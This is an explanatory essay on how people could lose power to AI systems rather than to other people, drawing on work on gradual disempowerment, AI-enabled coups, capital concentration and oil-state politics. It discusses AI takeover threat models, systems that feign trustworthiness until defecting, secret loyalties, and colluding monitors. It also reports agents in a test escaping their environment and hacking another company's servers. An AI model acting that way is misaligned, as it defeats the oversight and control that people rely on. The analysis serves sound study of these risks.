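# How people could lose power to AI systems, as distinct from losing it to other people

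## What the claim is and where it came from

Human disempowerment by AI is a possible future in which people as a whole lose the ability to direct resources and shape outcomes, and AI systems gain it. This differs from the more familiar worry that AI will make a few people rich or powerful at everyone else's expense, because even the rich and powerful would eventually lose their ability to shape events. The claim is about what would follow if AI systems did most work, including managing and deciding, better or more cheaply than people do.

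Competition is the route that gets the most attention. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* imagines a hammer manufacturer whose chief executive would rather keep the staff. A rival buys robots that make hammers faster and AI agents that run the office. Most customers want the cheapest hammer, so the chief executive has to do the same or go out of business, though nobody in the story wants people to lose their place. People can also lose power by delegating decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. These politicians keep their seats, but the substance of their decisions comes from the AI systems. Limits on AI systems can also fail, as when an agent gets out of the test environment its developers built and acts where nobody authorised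 it to. These routes reinforce one another, since a firm under competitive pressure has a reason to delegate more and to loosen its limits.

### The basic terms

Power here means the ability to direct resources and shape outcomes. For example, residents have some power over their town's buses if they can change the routes by voting.

Formal control is the legal right to decide, and effective control is the ability to make the outcome follow one's wishes. The two usually go together, but people can keep the first and lose the second. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a general whose automated units ignore an order, so that the general still has formal control of the army but has lost effective control of it. It also draws this contrast for money, with an investor who owns shares in ever more profitable companies while advisers manipulate the investor into thinking that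 the money has had an effect. The distinction matters because a law that reserves a decision for people protects formal control but may do little for effective control.

Alignment is the extent to which a system does what people want. The word usually describes AI programs. For example, a coding assistant is aligned in one respect if it fixes the bug its user reported instead of deleting the test that exposed it. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to institutions. In their sense, an economy is aligned to some extent if consumers can reliably buy coffee, even if it is unjust or does not satisfy everyone.

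Containment means keeping AI systems within limits people have set, by technical, legal, economic or social means. Examples include testing a system on a computer with no internet connection, or a rule that only a human judge may pass sentence. Containment matters most when alignment is in doubt, but a system can have either without the other.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than ever, but their share of influence shrinks. Their example is many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools, wider audiences and stronger ties between tribes than before, but remain marginal within modern states. This form could be hard to notice, because economic growth and living standards might both look excellent throughout. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure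 even basic needs, for instance because AI-run firms have bid up the price of land and energy beyond what households can pay.

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control against human wishes. A program that copied itself out of a laboratory and incapacitated the people able to shut it down would be attempting one. Some writers use the term more broadly, for any way that AI systems with undesirable goals could end up making the most important decisions. The narrower sense is more useful because it lets us distinguish a takeover from other ways people could lose power to AI systems.

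### Speed and intent

Accounts of AI catastrophe often conflate whether people lose power suddenly or gradually with whether any AI system intends the loss. A system intends it, in this sense, if it plans to gain or keep control, even as a step towards something else. It doesn't need malice or an inner life. In a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips removes people because they might switch it off, and that counts as intent.

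The stock image is of a loss both sudden and intended, so it is tempting to assume that a gradual loss must be an accident. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, comes close to this. Chin rates six risks on seven dimensions, one of which is intent. Sudden loss of control gets the rating "variable", on the ground that the AI needs only enough competence to make and execute plans that end in catastrophe. Gradual loss of control gets "unintentional". That leaves no place for AI systems that seek power slowly, and it is not obvious why they should be incapable of patience. Treating the questions separately gives four cases:

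| | No AI system intends it | AI systems intend it |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | A fault spreads within hours through automated markets, power grids and supply chains that people can no longer run themselves. | A superintelligent system hides its aims until it can win, then seizes control in days. |
| **Gradual** | Firms and governments replace people with AI one post at a time, because each replacement saves money or wins an advantage. | AI systems make themselves useful for years, gather influence as they do so, and one day stop obeying. |

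The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is a small precedent for the sudden accident. Leading US share indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, and the fall erased almost $1 trillion of market value. Investigators traced it to one very large sell order and the selling by high-frequency algorithms that followed. Chin uses the episode as a precedent for gradual loss of control, since trading had shifted to machines over years. It seems better evidence for the narrower point that gradually growing dependence on machines can end in sudden failure. It is weak evidence of a lasting loss, because the market rebounded so quickly.

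Chin compares the sudden and deliberate case to the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973. Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the congressional vote to 44 percent six months earlier, but the army still defected, and 17 years of military dictatorship followed. Formal control counted for little once the army stopped obeying. The soldiers were human, so the analogy carries over only if AI systems could organise something similar.

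In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction between two kinds of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. On the "decisive" hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In this second case, a disturbance starts in one place, spreads along the links between systems, grows through feedback, and at some threshold pushes the whole system into a different state.

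She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. False content has polluted public debate, criminals break into household devices, surveillance has spread to democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. These conditions are assumptions in a thought experiment, so they aren't evidence of what will happen.

Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses do not exactly match the rows of the table. Her accumulative path is slow for years and then very fast. Much of the damage in the 2040 story comes from people using AI against other people, and such a collapse might leave nobody in charge, not even AI systems. So the accumulative hypothesis describes how disasters build up, and a transfer of power to AI is only one of the disasters it could cover.

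### How the idea developed

The fear of losing power to machines is older than the computer. According to Kasirzadeh, the novelist Samuel Butler alluded in 1863 to the possibility that machines would dominate humanity. The mathematician Alan Turing took up the concern at the start of the 1950s, warning that intelligent machines would eventually take control.

Bostrom added evolutionary selection to the argument. His 2002 list of existential risks included the possibility that evolution erodes humanity's potential or its core values. He noted that this might take a long time and that early choices could still determine whether it happens. "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) describes scenarios in which unchecked competition keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being that people care about. By 2014 he was using the phrase "a Disneyland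 with no children" for a civilisation that keeps growing after it has optimised consciousness away. Competition can lead to such an outcome even if no participant wants it, because what survives need not be what anyone values.

In *Ascended Economy?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2016) applied the argument to companies instead of evolution. He first describes a car battery maker whose inventor, workers, chief executive and shareholders all have their own reasons for taking part, and whose batteries help a mother drive her child to football practice. Then an algorithm replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers, and a business-running program replaces the chief executive. Each change is a sound decision for profit. Next, an algorithm-run fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated firms. In Alexander's smallest example, one firm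 turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could trade indefinitely, whether or not any person wanted either product.

Alexander also raised the main objection to his own scenario. The first companies must sell to people, the next must sell to companies that sell to people, and so on, so production should always trace back to something people want. Ownership should likewise trace back to human shareholders. He thought a closed loop could form only by accident, or if a hundred layers of firms each departed slightly from what the layer below it wanted. He also did not expect the future to look like this, because he thought a superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone had built an economy around it. The objection is a good one, but it shows only that people would have formal control as shareholders, not that the companies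 would still do what the shareholders wanted.

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered two reasons why they might not. One is that machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure over short periods, and many important goals can't be measured that way. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to persuade a voter than to help him work out whom to vote for. As AI systems grow stronger, the gap between the measured goal and the real one grows. People can patch the measures for a while, but eventually the patching becomes too complicated for human reasoning and must also be done by trial and error. Christiano doubted that there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

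His other reason is that training may produce AI systems that seek influence. Such systems would do well in training because that is a good way to gain influence, and developers who reward systems for seeming trustworthy may only teach them to seem so. The systems would behave usefully until society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once, and then they would have less reason to cooperate. Christiano admitted that he did not know how often training would produce such systems. He also saw some hope, because training changes systems in small steps and might get them roughly right before they are sophisticated enough to pretend to be trustworthy.

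Readers took the post as a story of peaceful decline, but the researcher Carl Shulman objected to that reading in the comments. He pointed out that AI systems in charge would also control the military force and would use it against people who resisted, so a takeover that began slowly could still end in violence. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says the most likely dangerous world is one where very few humans understand the most important domains, and that this changes how he pictures AI systems taking over.

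Christiano was asking what happens if developers fail to make AI systems do what their users intend. Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose power even if every AI system follows its local instructions, because economies, cultures and states serve people largely for as long as they need them. They called this slow loss of power gradual disempowerment, now its usual name. Their argument depends much more on how institutions work than on how developers train AI systems.

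In 2016 Alexander wrote that algorithms were not yet up to many difficult business decisions. Ten years later, CBS News says AI increasingly excels in areas including frontier mathematics, science, programming, writing, art and music, and Meta, Google and OpenAI all offer assistants that take over parts of a person's work and daily organisation. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by taking actions of their own, can also do damage that nobody asked for. During a test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, agents found a way to communicate, reached the internet and spent days hacking into another company's servers. AI appears to lag in physical work, since CBS News describes robots that pack boxes or build houses better than people only as something that advances in robotics could bring. Even for mental work, CBS News claims only that AI may soon be better than people at nearly all tasks, which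 is still short of the condition the argument starts from.

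## Losing power to AI, or to other people

Most people could lose power to other people who use AI, or to the AI systems themselves. A citizen with no say over taxes or police might not be able to tell which has happened, since machines might enforce the rules in both cases. A fairly good test is whether the outcome would change if the people formally in charge wanted something else. If it would, those people have effective control, however few they are. If AI systems would produce the same outcome regardless of what anyone wanted, power has passed to AI.

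### Five cases

The easiest case to classify is a dictator whose AI army obeys every order. If the dictator decides to spare a rebel town, the machines spare it. Everyone else in the country has lost nearly all their power, but to a person, so this is power concentration. The case is easy only because it assumes obedience. A real dictator couldn't be sure that the army would obey an unwelcome order, such as an order to disarm, until giving it.

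Now suppose that a few people own firms that run without workers. If the owners would rather have hospitals than data centres, the firms build hospitals, and again people have the power. But a single owner who gave up profit might lose the business to competitors, like the hammer manufacturer who has to buy robots. We should therefore ask whether each owner could change course alone and whether all of them could do so together. If they could do so only by agreement, they have a coordination problem. That is bad, but the AI systems would still do what the owners jointly decided.

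Owners who approve whatever their AI advises are harder to classify, because their control depends on why they approve. If the advice changes whenever their wishes do, they have effective control and do very little work. If the adviser would recommend the same merger whatever they wanted, and they would sign anyway, they have only formal control. The adviser might also shape what the owners want. The outcome would then match their wishes, and would have been different if they had wished differently, but the adviser is the reason they wish for it. To detect this, the test has to consider what the owners would want without the adviser's influence. That baseline is hard to define, because everyone's wishes are shaped by something.

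A company with no human beneficiary may have nobody inside it who holds power over it. For example, a trust could own a firm's shares and have an AI trustee whose only instruction is to make the firm grow. If legislators or judges could redirect or close the firm, people would still have the power over it that a state has over any company. They would not have that power if the state depended on the firm too heavily to act.

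A parliament that ratifies laws drafted by AI can always reject a draft, but its members may not be able to get the law they want. Suppose they want a lower pension age. If they can ask for a new draft and get one that lowers it, they have much the same power as any legislature with capable clerks. If nobody in parliament can write an alternative or tell what the draft does, they can only delay. Most real parliaments would probably fall in between, with members controlling the pension age but not knowing what the rest of a long bill does. People could therefore lose power to AI over some decisions while keeping it over others.

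### Accounts in which some people win

Several of the best-known warnings about AI and power describe a shift between people. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives the economic version. It starts from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth keeps concentrating unless redistribution, wars or wasteful heirs interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital, meaning everything productive besides labour, has always needed workers. Someone with two hands gains little from a third hammer. So when the rich accumulated capital, each unit earned less and wages rose. They compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. If every owner digs more of them, water becomes so cheap that the owners' combined income falls.

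Robots that can do the workers' jobs would stay useful as they multiplied, because a shortage of workers would no longer limit what they could produce. Nearly all income would go to whoever owned the robots, whereas capital's share of income in developed countries has historically been between 20 and 40 percent.

Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for US wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, and the poorer half own 1%. Poorer families' wealth is often a house, and a cheap house would contribute little to an automated economy. The gap would keep growing, because the rich tend to save more and can buy into private companies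 that small investors can't. Eventually, nearly everything would belong to those who started out rich, saved the most, took the right amount of risk, and bound their heirs to do the same.

Trammell and Patel assume, almost without saying so, that people will control AI. They suppose that AI will do the investing and that everyone with the same budget will get equally good advice, which implies that the adviser works for the investor. In the future they describe, even the entrepreneurs are "pieces of capital, owned and passed down."

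In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) says he thinks predictions that labour's share of income will fall to zero are too extreme. That could happen if machines were perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if the return on capital, after wear and obsolescence, stayed above what savers require no matter how much capital there was. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet, because it also makes last year's AI obsolete. Albrecht finds it plausible that capital's share rises a long way, perhaps to 60 or 70 percent, and then settles. If he is right, workers keep some bargaining power and the shift of power between people is milder. It would still matter a great deal whether people controlled the capital earning that share.

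Force is a quicker way to concentrate power. Coups have always needed helpers, such as soldiers willing to fire and officials willing to carry on working, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could take over these jobs, so that a small group or even one person could seize a country. They describe three dangers. The head of a state or company could deploy AI systems loyal only to that person. Someone with access to the training process could build in secret loyalties that tests fail to detect. And a few people could keep the most useful capabilities, such as hacking or military planning, to themselves. All three scenarios assume that the AI systems do what the plotters want and then hand over the power they win.

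*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes how people could lose power without a coup or a savings race. Employers and governments now benefit from educating and paying people. Once revenue comes from AI instead, powerful actors lose this incentive, much as some governments that live on oil neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine expect companies to freeze entry-level hiring first, then lay off increasingly senior staff in waves. They think power might then depend entirely on land, capital, resources and control over AI.

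This last account may not belong with the other two. Laine added a note to *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay he and Drago later worked into their series, to correct readers who thought its main concern was inequality between people. He was worried about humanity's collective position and about human agency, which is close to what human disempowerment means. But in this account, powerful people still decide where the money goes. Laine and Drago's long-term remedy is to align AI to individual users and give everyone control in the AI economy, which also assumes that people can control AI. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *The Intelligence Curse* (2026), Drago gave a qualified yes when asked whether outcomes could be dystopian even with alignment solved. His answer is a good reason to study power between people separately, but it isn't evidence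 that anyone will solve alignment.

### Whether the winners would stay in control

In *AI and the Human Condition*, an article in his technology newsletter Stratechery, Ben Thompson found it odd that the AI in Trammell and Patel's future would become so capable and yet remain under human control and under property law as people understood it in 2025. He considered it more realistic that people would lose control of such AI. He also argued that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, so it may not matter who owns the robots. He added that people may go on paying for human company, art and conversation because they come from humans, and compared this to how people found new work after farming's share of the US population fell from 81% in 1810 to 1% two centuries later.

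That last reason is relevant to whether labour loses its value at all. In notes added to their essay in January 2026, Trammell and Patel say their argument doesn't require machines to replace every kind of job. It only requires buyers to find the machine-made alternative close enough that they don't shift most of their spending to the human version.

Thompson's doubt about control is more of an intuition than an argument. Being better at a job doesn't by itself make an agent disobedient, and many shareholders own companies they couldn't run. Zvi Mowshowitz gives reasons for doubt in *Dos Capital*. He says Trammell and Patel have to assume, without saying so, that people remain the main holders of capital, that they can control their decisions and invest sensibly when AI minds far surpass theirs, and that everyone respects property claims at any scale, up to the ownership of galaxies. He thinks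 their conclusion follows from these assumptions by basic maths, but he sees no reason to grant them.

His main argument is a dilemma about ownership. If AI systems can own property, the best returns will go to the systems whose task is to get them, and AI will end up with nearly all the capital even if nobody takes anything from a human owner. If AI systems can't own property, they will struggle to trade in an economy that depends on them. Zvi adds that AI systems might also agree among themselves to respect one another's property and seize what people have left, as has often happened to groups that were rich but otherwise powerless. In a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay, a co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper likewise expected the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero, because AI systems would identify the important new kinds of capital before people did.

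The second half of the dilemma seems weaker than the first. Employees sign contracts for companies without owning the goods they buy or sell, and AI systems could do the same for human owners. A ban on AI ownership might therefore be workable, but it still leaves open whether the AI systems are loyal to those owners, and whether the owners could tell.

The way present AI systems fail gives some reason for optimism about their loyalty. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI who writes in his own name, makes this case in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, July 2026). He observes that when a current model goes wrong on a task, the failure is usually related to the task. The model follows only the letter of the instructions, or it breaks a rule to finish the task, even though any user would have wanted it to keep that rule. It generally does not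 pretend to work on the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated aim. If this is true, one AI system can monitor another without much risk that the two will conspire, and people can catch more failures by adding more monitors.

Barak calls this "bounded misalignment" and admits that he has not precisely defined it or justified the claim that it is the dominant pattern. He also says scheming could still appear in more capable systems. He expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink as AI does more of the work of building its successors, because staying level would take a remarkable coincidence. He is optimistic that it can shrink.

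That makes it reasonable to assume that people can mostly control the systems they have now. Trammell and Patel's heirs and a coup plotter would need the same control over far more capable systems, and the plotter would need it while using them to overthrow a government. The systems' loyalty would not be enough to keep people in control either. Owners served by an honest adviser can gradually stop forming wishes of their own, and after a generation nobody, including the owners, may be able to tell whether the owners are in control.

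### How one shift can bring on the other

Someone who uses AI to seize power may make it easier for the AI to keep that power. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotter has to trust AI systems with the means of taking over a country, and can't easily have people monitor those systems at the same time. The people who might have noticed that the AI had its own plans are often the same people who might have refused to take part. The commenter also said that if AI systems captured a country and handed it straight to the person who had asked for it, that would be an encouraging sign that alignment was working. This evidence may not be very strong, though, because a system planning to take power later might find a human figurehead useful for a while.

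Concentrated wealth could also cause people to lose power to AI systems that follow their instructions. Trammell and Patel advise anyone who wants their heirs to own a large share of the future to save almost everything and restrict what the heirs can do with it. They note that family trusts already make this easier than it once was, and that it may be much easier to commit an AI system to a policy than a person. An AI trustee could refuse to let an heir spend the fortune because the founder's instructions forbid it. The trustee would be perfectly aligned with the founder, even if the founder had been dead for eighty years. If most capital ended up in such trusts, no living person could redirect it, and it would be hard to say in what sense people still had power over the economy.

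Handing decisions to AI, even for routine administrative reasons, could also leave people under a dictator. Barak worries about a "country of IRS agents in a datacenter," AI systems that would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government told them to go after its opponents. An agency might bring in such systems simply because they are cheaper than inspectors. But each replacement removes someone who could have refused, and whoever can command the systems gains power that nobody meant to give them.

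Fear of AI can have a similar effect. Barak imagines that job losses turn the public against AI, and then terrorists use it to help carry out a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government panics and stops the general release of all new models, so only the laboratories and the security services have the best ones. Meanwhile, one or two internal models act in the outside world without authorization. By then a few people are in charge of the strongest systems, but it is no longer clear how well they control them.

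### When a safeguard against one makes the other worse

Barak lists this story among the ways the transition to advanced AI could go badly. The others are people using AI for a catastrophic attack, AI disempowering people or doing them mass harm, a few people taking over a democracy, and authoritarian countries gaining the upper hand. The last item on the list is what he calls a "hot mess," in which many lesser failures combine and no single cause explains the result. This is his best guess at how things will go badly, if they do.

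He made the list partly because a remedy for one item can make another worse. Restricting access to the strongest models makes misuse harder and may help with containment, but it also gives a few people capabilities that nobody else can match. Distributing the models widely prevents any small group from having a monopoly, but it leaves copies running where nobody can inspect them or switch them off.

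Obedience has the same problem. A system that reliably does what its operator wants is less likely to attempt an AI takeover, but it is also what a coup plotter needs. One response is to train AI systems to refuse to help with power grabs. Barak thinks good character matters but that relying on it to prevent a coup would fail. To stop a coup on its own initiative, a system would need the freedom to act against the people in charge of it, for example by leaking secrets. He doesn't want AI systems to have this freedom, and he doubts that a system confined to a classified network would know enough about the outside world to tell a power grab from a legitimate order. Refusing seems less dangerous than leaking, since the system only has to do nothing. But the ability to refuse still gives the system a veto, and somebody has to decide when the veto applies.

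Taxes can have this effect too. A tax on consumption looks attractive as a way to reduce inequality between people, because it leaves investment alone, but Zvi objects that AI systems don't consume in the relevant sense. The economist Tyler Cowen suggests taxing what people spend on health care or on homes in good locations. Such a tax would fall on people and not on AI systems, so wealth would move towards AI even faster. This matters only if AI systems hold wealth of their own, a possibility that Trammell and Patel leave out.

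Some measures help with both problems. Barak prefers to give courts, legislatures, the press and ordinary citizens access to strong AI, and to use AI systems as monitors that follow narrow rules and whose memories people can erase. Such a monitor could read classified files that no outside human could see. This works only if the monitors don't collude with the systems they watch, so the proposal depends heavily on his view of how current models fail.

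### Whether the difference matters to those who lose

Nearly everyone alive would lose power in either case. The difference may seem academic to someone whose work is worth nothing and whose vote changes nothing, since they live on whatever the people or systems in charge choose to give them. Zvi writes that once people without capital have no leverage, supporting them is charity, even if a government does it. Barak would not call it a good future if either AI or a small group of unelected people controlled humanity, even if humanity were comfortable.

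This is a fair point about life afterwards, but there would still be differences, including in leverage. Trammell and Patel think democracy could outlast the need for workers, because real power may come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. People could keep enough destructive power to demand a say, much as people who no longer do physical work stay fit by going to the gym. The gradual disempowerment author who commented on the essay was not convinced. Engineered viruses endanger people, but they threaten a state less as it relies more on machines. If the threat did work, it would only give the state a reason to want fewer people, or to keep them where they could do no harm.

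The point about viruses applies most strongly to AI rulers. A human oligarch can catch a virus, needs clean air and farmland, and may have a daughter who is appalled by what he does. Human rulers also quarrel and die, which has ended many tyrannies, although Trammell and Patel mention that the owners of the future might not die. Human rule would not necessarily be kinder, since a cruel dictator could easily be worse to live under than an indifferent machine.

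The difference matters more before people lose power, while they can still choose what to prevent. A law that moved shares from ten billionaires to the whole population would greatly reduce power concentration, but it would do very little if owning shares no longer gave people control over companies. The two dangers also divide people differently. A billionaire who expects to be among the winners has a selfish reason to welcome power concentration, but would lose out along with everyone else if control passed to AI. The same person might therefore oppose a wealth tax and support strict limits on what AI systems may decide.

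## Whether institutions serve people because they need them

Drago and Laine expect governments to neglect their citizens once revenue comes from AI. Kulveit and colleagues make a more general version of this argument, which covers economies and cultures as well as states. It has roughly six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
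2. They do so partly because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people's work, thinking and cooperation.
3. AI can take over much of the work and thinking, so institutions come to depend on people less.
4. People then also lose much of their ability to steer institutions deliberately.
5. Where an institution already rewards harmful behaviour, AI systems pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
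6. When one institution stops serving people, the damage spreads to others.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that these steps would likely end in human disempowerment, perhaps in its absolute form.

In the second step, Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit alignment. Explicit alignment comes from what people do to steer an institution, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit alignment is a side effect of the institution's need for people. For example, a city that needs bus drivers has to leave them able to live within reach of the depot, whether or not they vote. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit alignment may matter more for states. They also think people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it. That may well be true, but having no such society to compare with also makes the claim hard to test.

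The first step claims only that institutions serve people fairly well, which they can do while still being unjust. Some critics would reject even that. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. This suggests that explicit alignment is weak in the United States, but it doesn't refute the argument, which only requires that people have something left to lose. The finding might even support the argument. If votes count for so little, one possible reason ordinary Americans still get schools and roads is that the people with influence need workers who can read and get to work.

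The fifth step differs somewhat from the others because it doesn't depend on whether institutions need people. A company that profits from misleading its customers already has a bad incentive, and AI could make it better at misleading them. That would be a problem even if the company kept all its staff.

### Taxes, soldiers and officials

The argument is clearest for states. A government that lives on taxes collects more when its people are healthy, skilled and employed. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive and responsive because they relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. On this account, governments paid for schools partly because they needed skilled workers, and extended political rights partly because they needed motivated soldiers. Something similar may have happened in South Korea and Taiwan,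 where authoritarian governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, and both became democracies after two generations. If AI firms came to pay most of the taxes, governments would get little revenue back from spending on schools.

Soldiers and police can refuse to help a government, just as they can refuse to help a coup. The government also has to avoid doing too much harm to the groups it recruits from, because otherwise its own forces might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else did. Automated forces would weaken both restraints. AI surveillance could also let a government stop protests before they began, weakening the threat of revolt, which has been the last resort of people with no other influence.

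Officials matter because no law covers every case. A caseworker decides whether a form that arrived a day late still counts, and a judge decides what a vague clause means. Kulveit and colleagues think this discretion keeps states at least somewhat tied to human values. AI systems could take over both making these decisions and writing the rules. The rules might then become too complicated to follow without AI, and people might need still more AI to review a decision.

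Governments would have good reasons to make these changes. Rival states might gain an advantage by automating first. AI administrators would probably be cheaper than human ones, and if governments could control them, they wouldn't take bribes or build followings of their own. Citizens might see lower crime and better public services, so they could easily welcome each step.

Slave plantations needed workers and treated them horribly, so being needed is not enough to protect people. Their protection comes from being able to withhold what the institution needs, by striking, deserting or refusing to pay. The more precise claim is therefore that AI would make such refusals harmless, since an employer who can run the factory without the strikers doesn't have to worry about a strike.

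Human discretion can also harm people. County registrars in the American South used theirs for decades to keep Black citizens from voting, and the Chilean soldiers who turned on Allende were refusing to obey an elected government. An AI police force that reliably followed court orders could protect citizens better than a human force that picked which orders to follow. But it would protect them only through explicit control, so if somebody captured the courts, there would be no human officers to object.

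This dependence on people is also the best reason to think that explicit control, such as voting, would weaken once institutions no longer needed them. Suppose a president loses an election and refuses to leave. Today the president would need thousands of clerks, officers and tax collectors to keep working, and most other people to keep paying their taxes. The losing side usually accepts a result partly because it can't count on that cooperation. With an automated state, the president might need only the access codes, so there would be much less to make anyone respect the result.

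In this example, power passes to the president and not to AI. The loss of implicit alignment explains why most people would lose their influence over the state, but not why the rulers would lose theirs. To explain that, Kulveit and colleagues need further mechanisms, such as rulers coming to rely on AI advice they can't judge, or competition between states that puts any government that insists on human decisions at a disadvantage. Without such a mechanism, the argument leads to the conclusion that power would become concentrated in the rulers.

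### What oil money did to governments

Kulveit and colleagues also published their argument as a position paper at a machine-learning conference. Position papers defend a view, so most of the support has to come from evidence that other people gathered. The closest historical test is the rentier state, which gets much of its revenue from sources such as oil exports instead of from its citizens. Oil can bring in a lot of money while employing very few people. If governments serve their citizens because they need them, governments with oil should be less accountable to their citizens.

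In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested this on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state's level of democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its exports of oil, gas and coal as a share of the economy. Then he checked whether high exports went with a lower score five years later. He allowed for the state's income, its earlier score, the Muslim share of its population, and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich industrial countries.

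Higher fuel exports were associated with less democracy. The model implied a democracy score 1.5 points lower for a state whose fuel exports equaled about 45 percent of its economy, as in Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait in the mid-1990s. Exports of metals and ores had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products didn't. Farming needs far more workers for the same export value and leaves most of the money in private hands, so this contrast suggests that the harm comes from revenue a government can collect without many people's help, rather than from selling raw materials in general.

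Ross was less successful at showing why this happens. States that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic a year later, and adding taxes to the model reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent. This fits the idea that people who pay for a government demand a say in it, but the link faded when he looked two or three years ahead. Adding government spending, which could buy off opposition, reduced the oil effect by 7 percent. Adding military spending reduced it by 6 percent, and the link between military spending and democracy was only marginally significant. Each of these explanations seems to account for a fairly small part of the pattern. Ross also cites the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but found little evidence that taxation there had ever led to demands for democracy.

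A more basic problem is that countries with oil differ from countries without it in many other ways. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each country only with itself at other times, a method called country fixed effects. Ross mentions in a footnote that when he did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

Haber and Menaldo (2007), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, an early draft of their work, designed their study to address this problem. They asked what an oil state would have been like if nobody had found oil there. They used Colombia as the stand-in for Venezuela, which discovered oil in 1917. The two had been one country until 1830, and both were still poor, racially divided and authoritarian in 1917. Haber and Menaldo also traced how much of each government's revenue came from oil or minerals, as far back as 1821 for Mexico and 1814 for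 Norway. They found no general effect on democracy in either direction, although they accepted that particular dictators had used oil money to stay in power.

The study's method required leaving out some of the most important cases. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait were already major producers when they became independent, so there was no earlier period to compare. Oman's type of government had never changed. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of change over time, but the rentier theory predicts just such cases, in which rulers never face a successful demand for democracy.

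In a larger study with data from 1800 to 2006, Haber and Menaldo (2011) judged that resource wealth had helped, or at least not harmed, democracy in 45 of 53 resource-reliant states. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reexamined the same data and objected that this count had no control group. Most oil states became more democratic over time, but states without oil moved further and faster.

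Andersen and Ross also argued that most of those two centuries could tell us very little. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did by 1949. Until the 1970s, moreover, a handful of foreign companies took most of the profit from oil outside the West. A wave of nationalisations and new contracts then moved the profit to governments. When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980, they found a strong one afterwards, even with country fixed effects:

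| Period | Rate of transition to democracy |
|---|---|
| 1940 to 1980 | Almost exactly the same with and without oil |
| After 1980, oil producers defined by at least $100 of oil per person | More than twice as high without oil |
| After 1980, oil producers defined by at least $500 of oil per person | Five times as high without oil |

We should be a little suspicious when researchers split a dataset at the point where a result appears. But the nationalisations are an independent reason to expect a change, and any break between 1982 and 1990 gives the same result. A separate problem is that standard methods drop countries with missing data. When Lall estimated the missing values instead, his results also supported Andersen and Ross over Haber and Menaldo.

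Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that oil is associated with a nontrivial reduction in democracy worldwide, but that the link varies a lot between regions and kinds of institution. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, are more sceptical, arguing that there is substantial evidence against a general political curse and that researchers have mistaken the results of particular events in the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide pattern. Ross's own figures give them some support. When he controlled for other distinctive features of the Arabian Peninsula, the estimated effect of oil shrank by about 60 percent, though it remained statistically significant.

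On balance, oil money probably has made dictatorships last longer since about 1980, at least in some regions. The timing suggests that oil harmed democracy only once the profits reached the government. If private AI firms kept most of their profits, as the foreign oil companies once did, a government would still depend on other taxpayers. But if those taxpayers had little income left, the government would depend on the AI firms instead, and citizens would have no more leverage than in an oil state.

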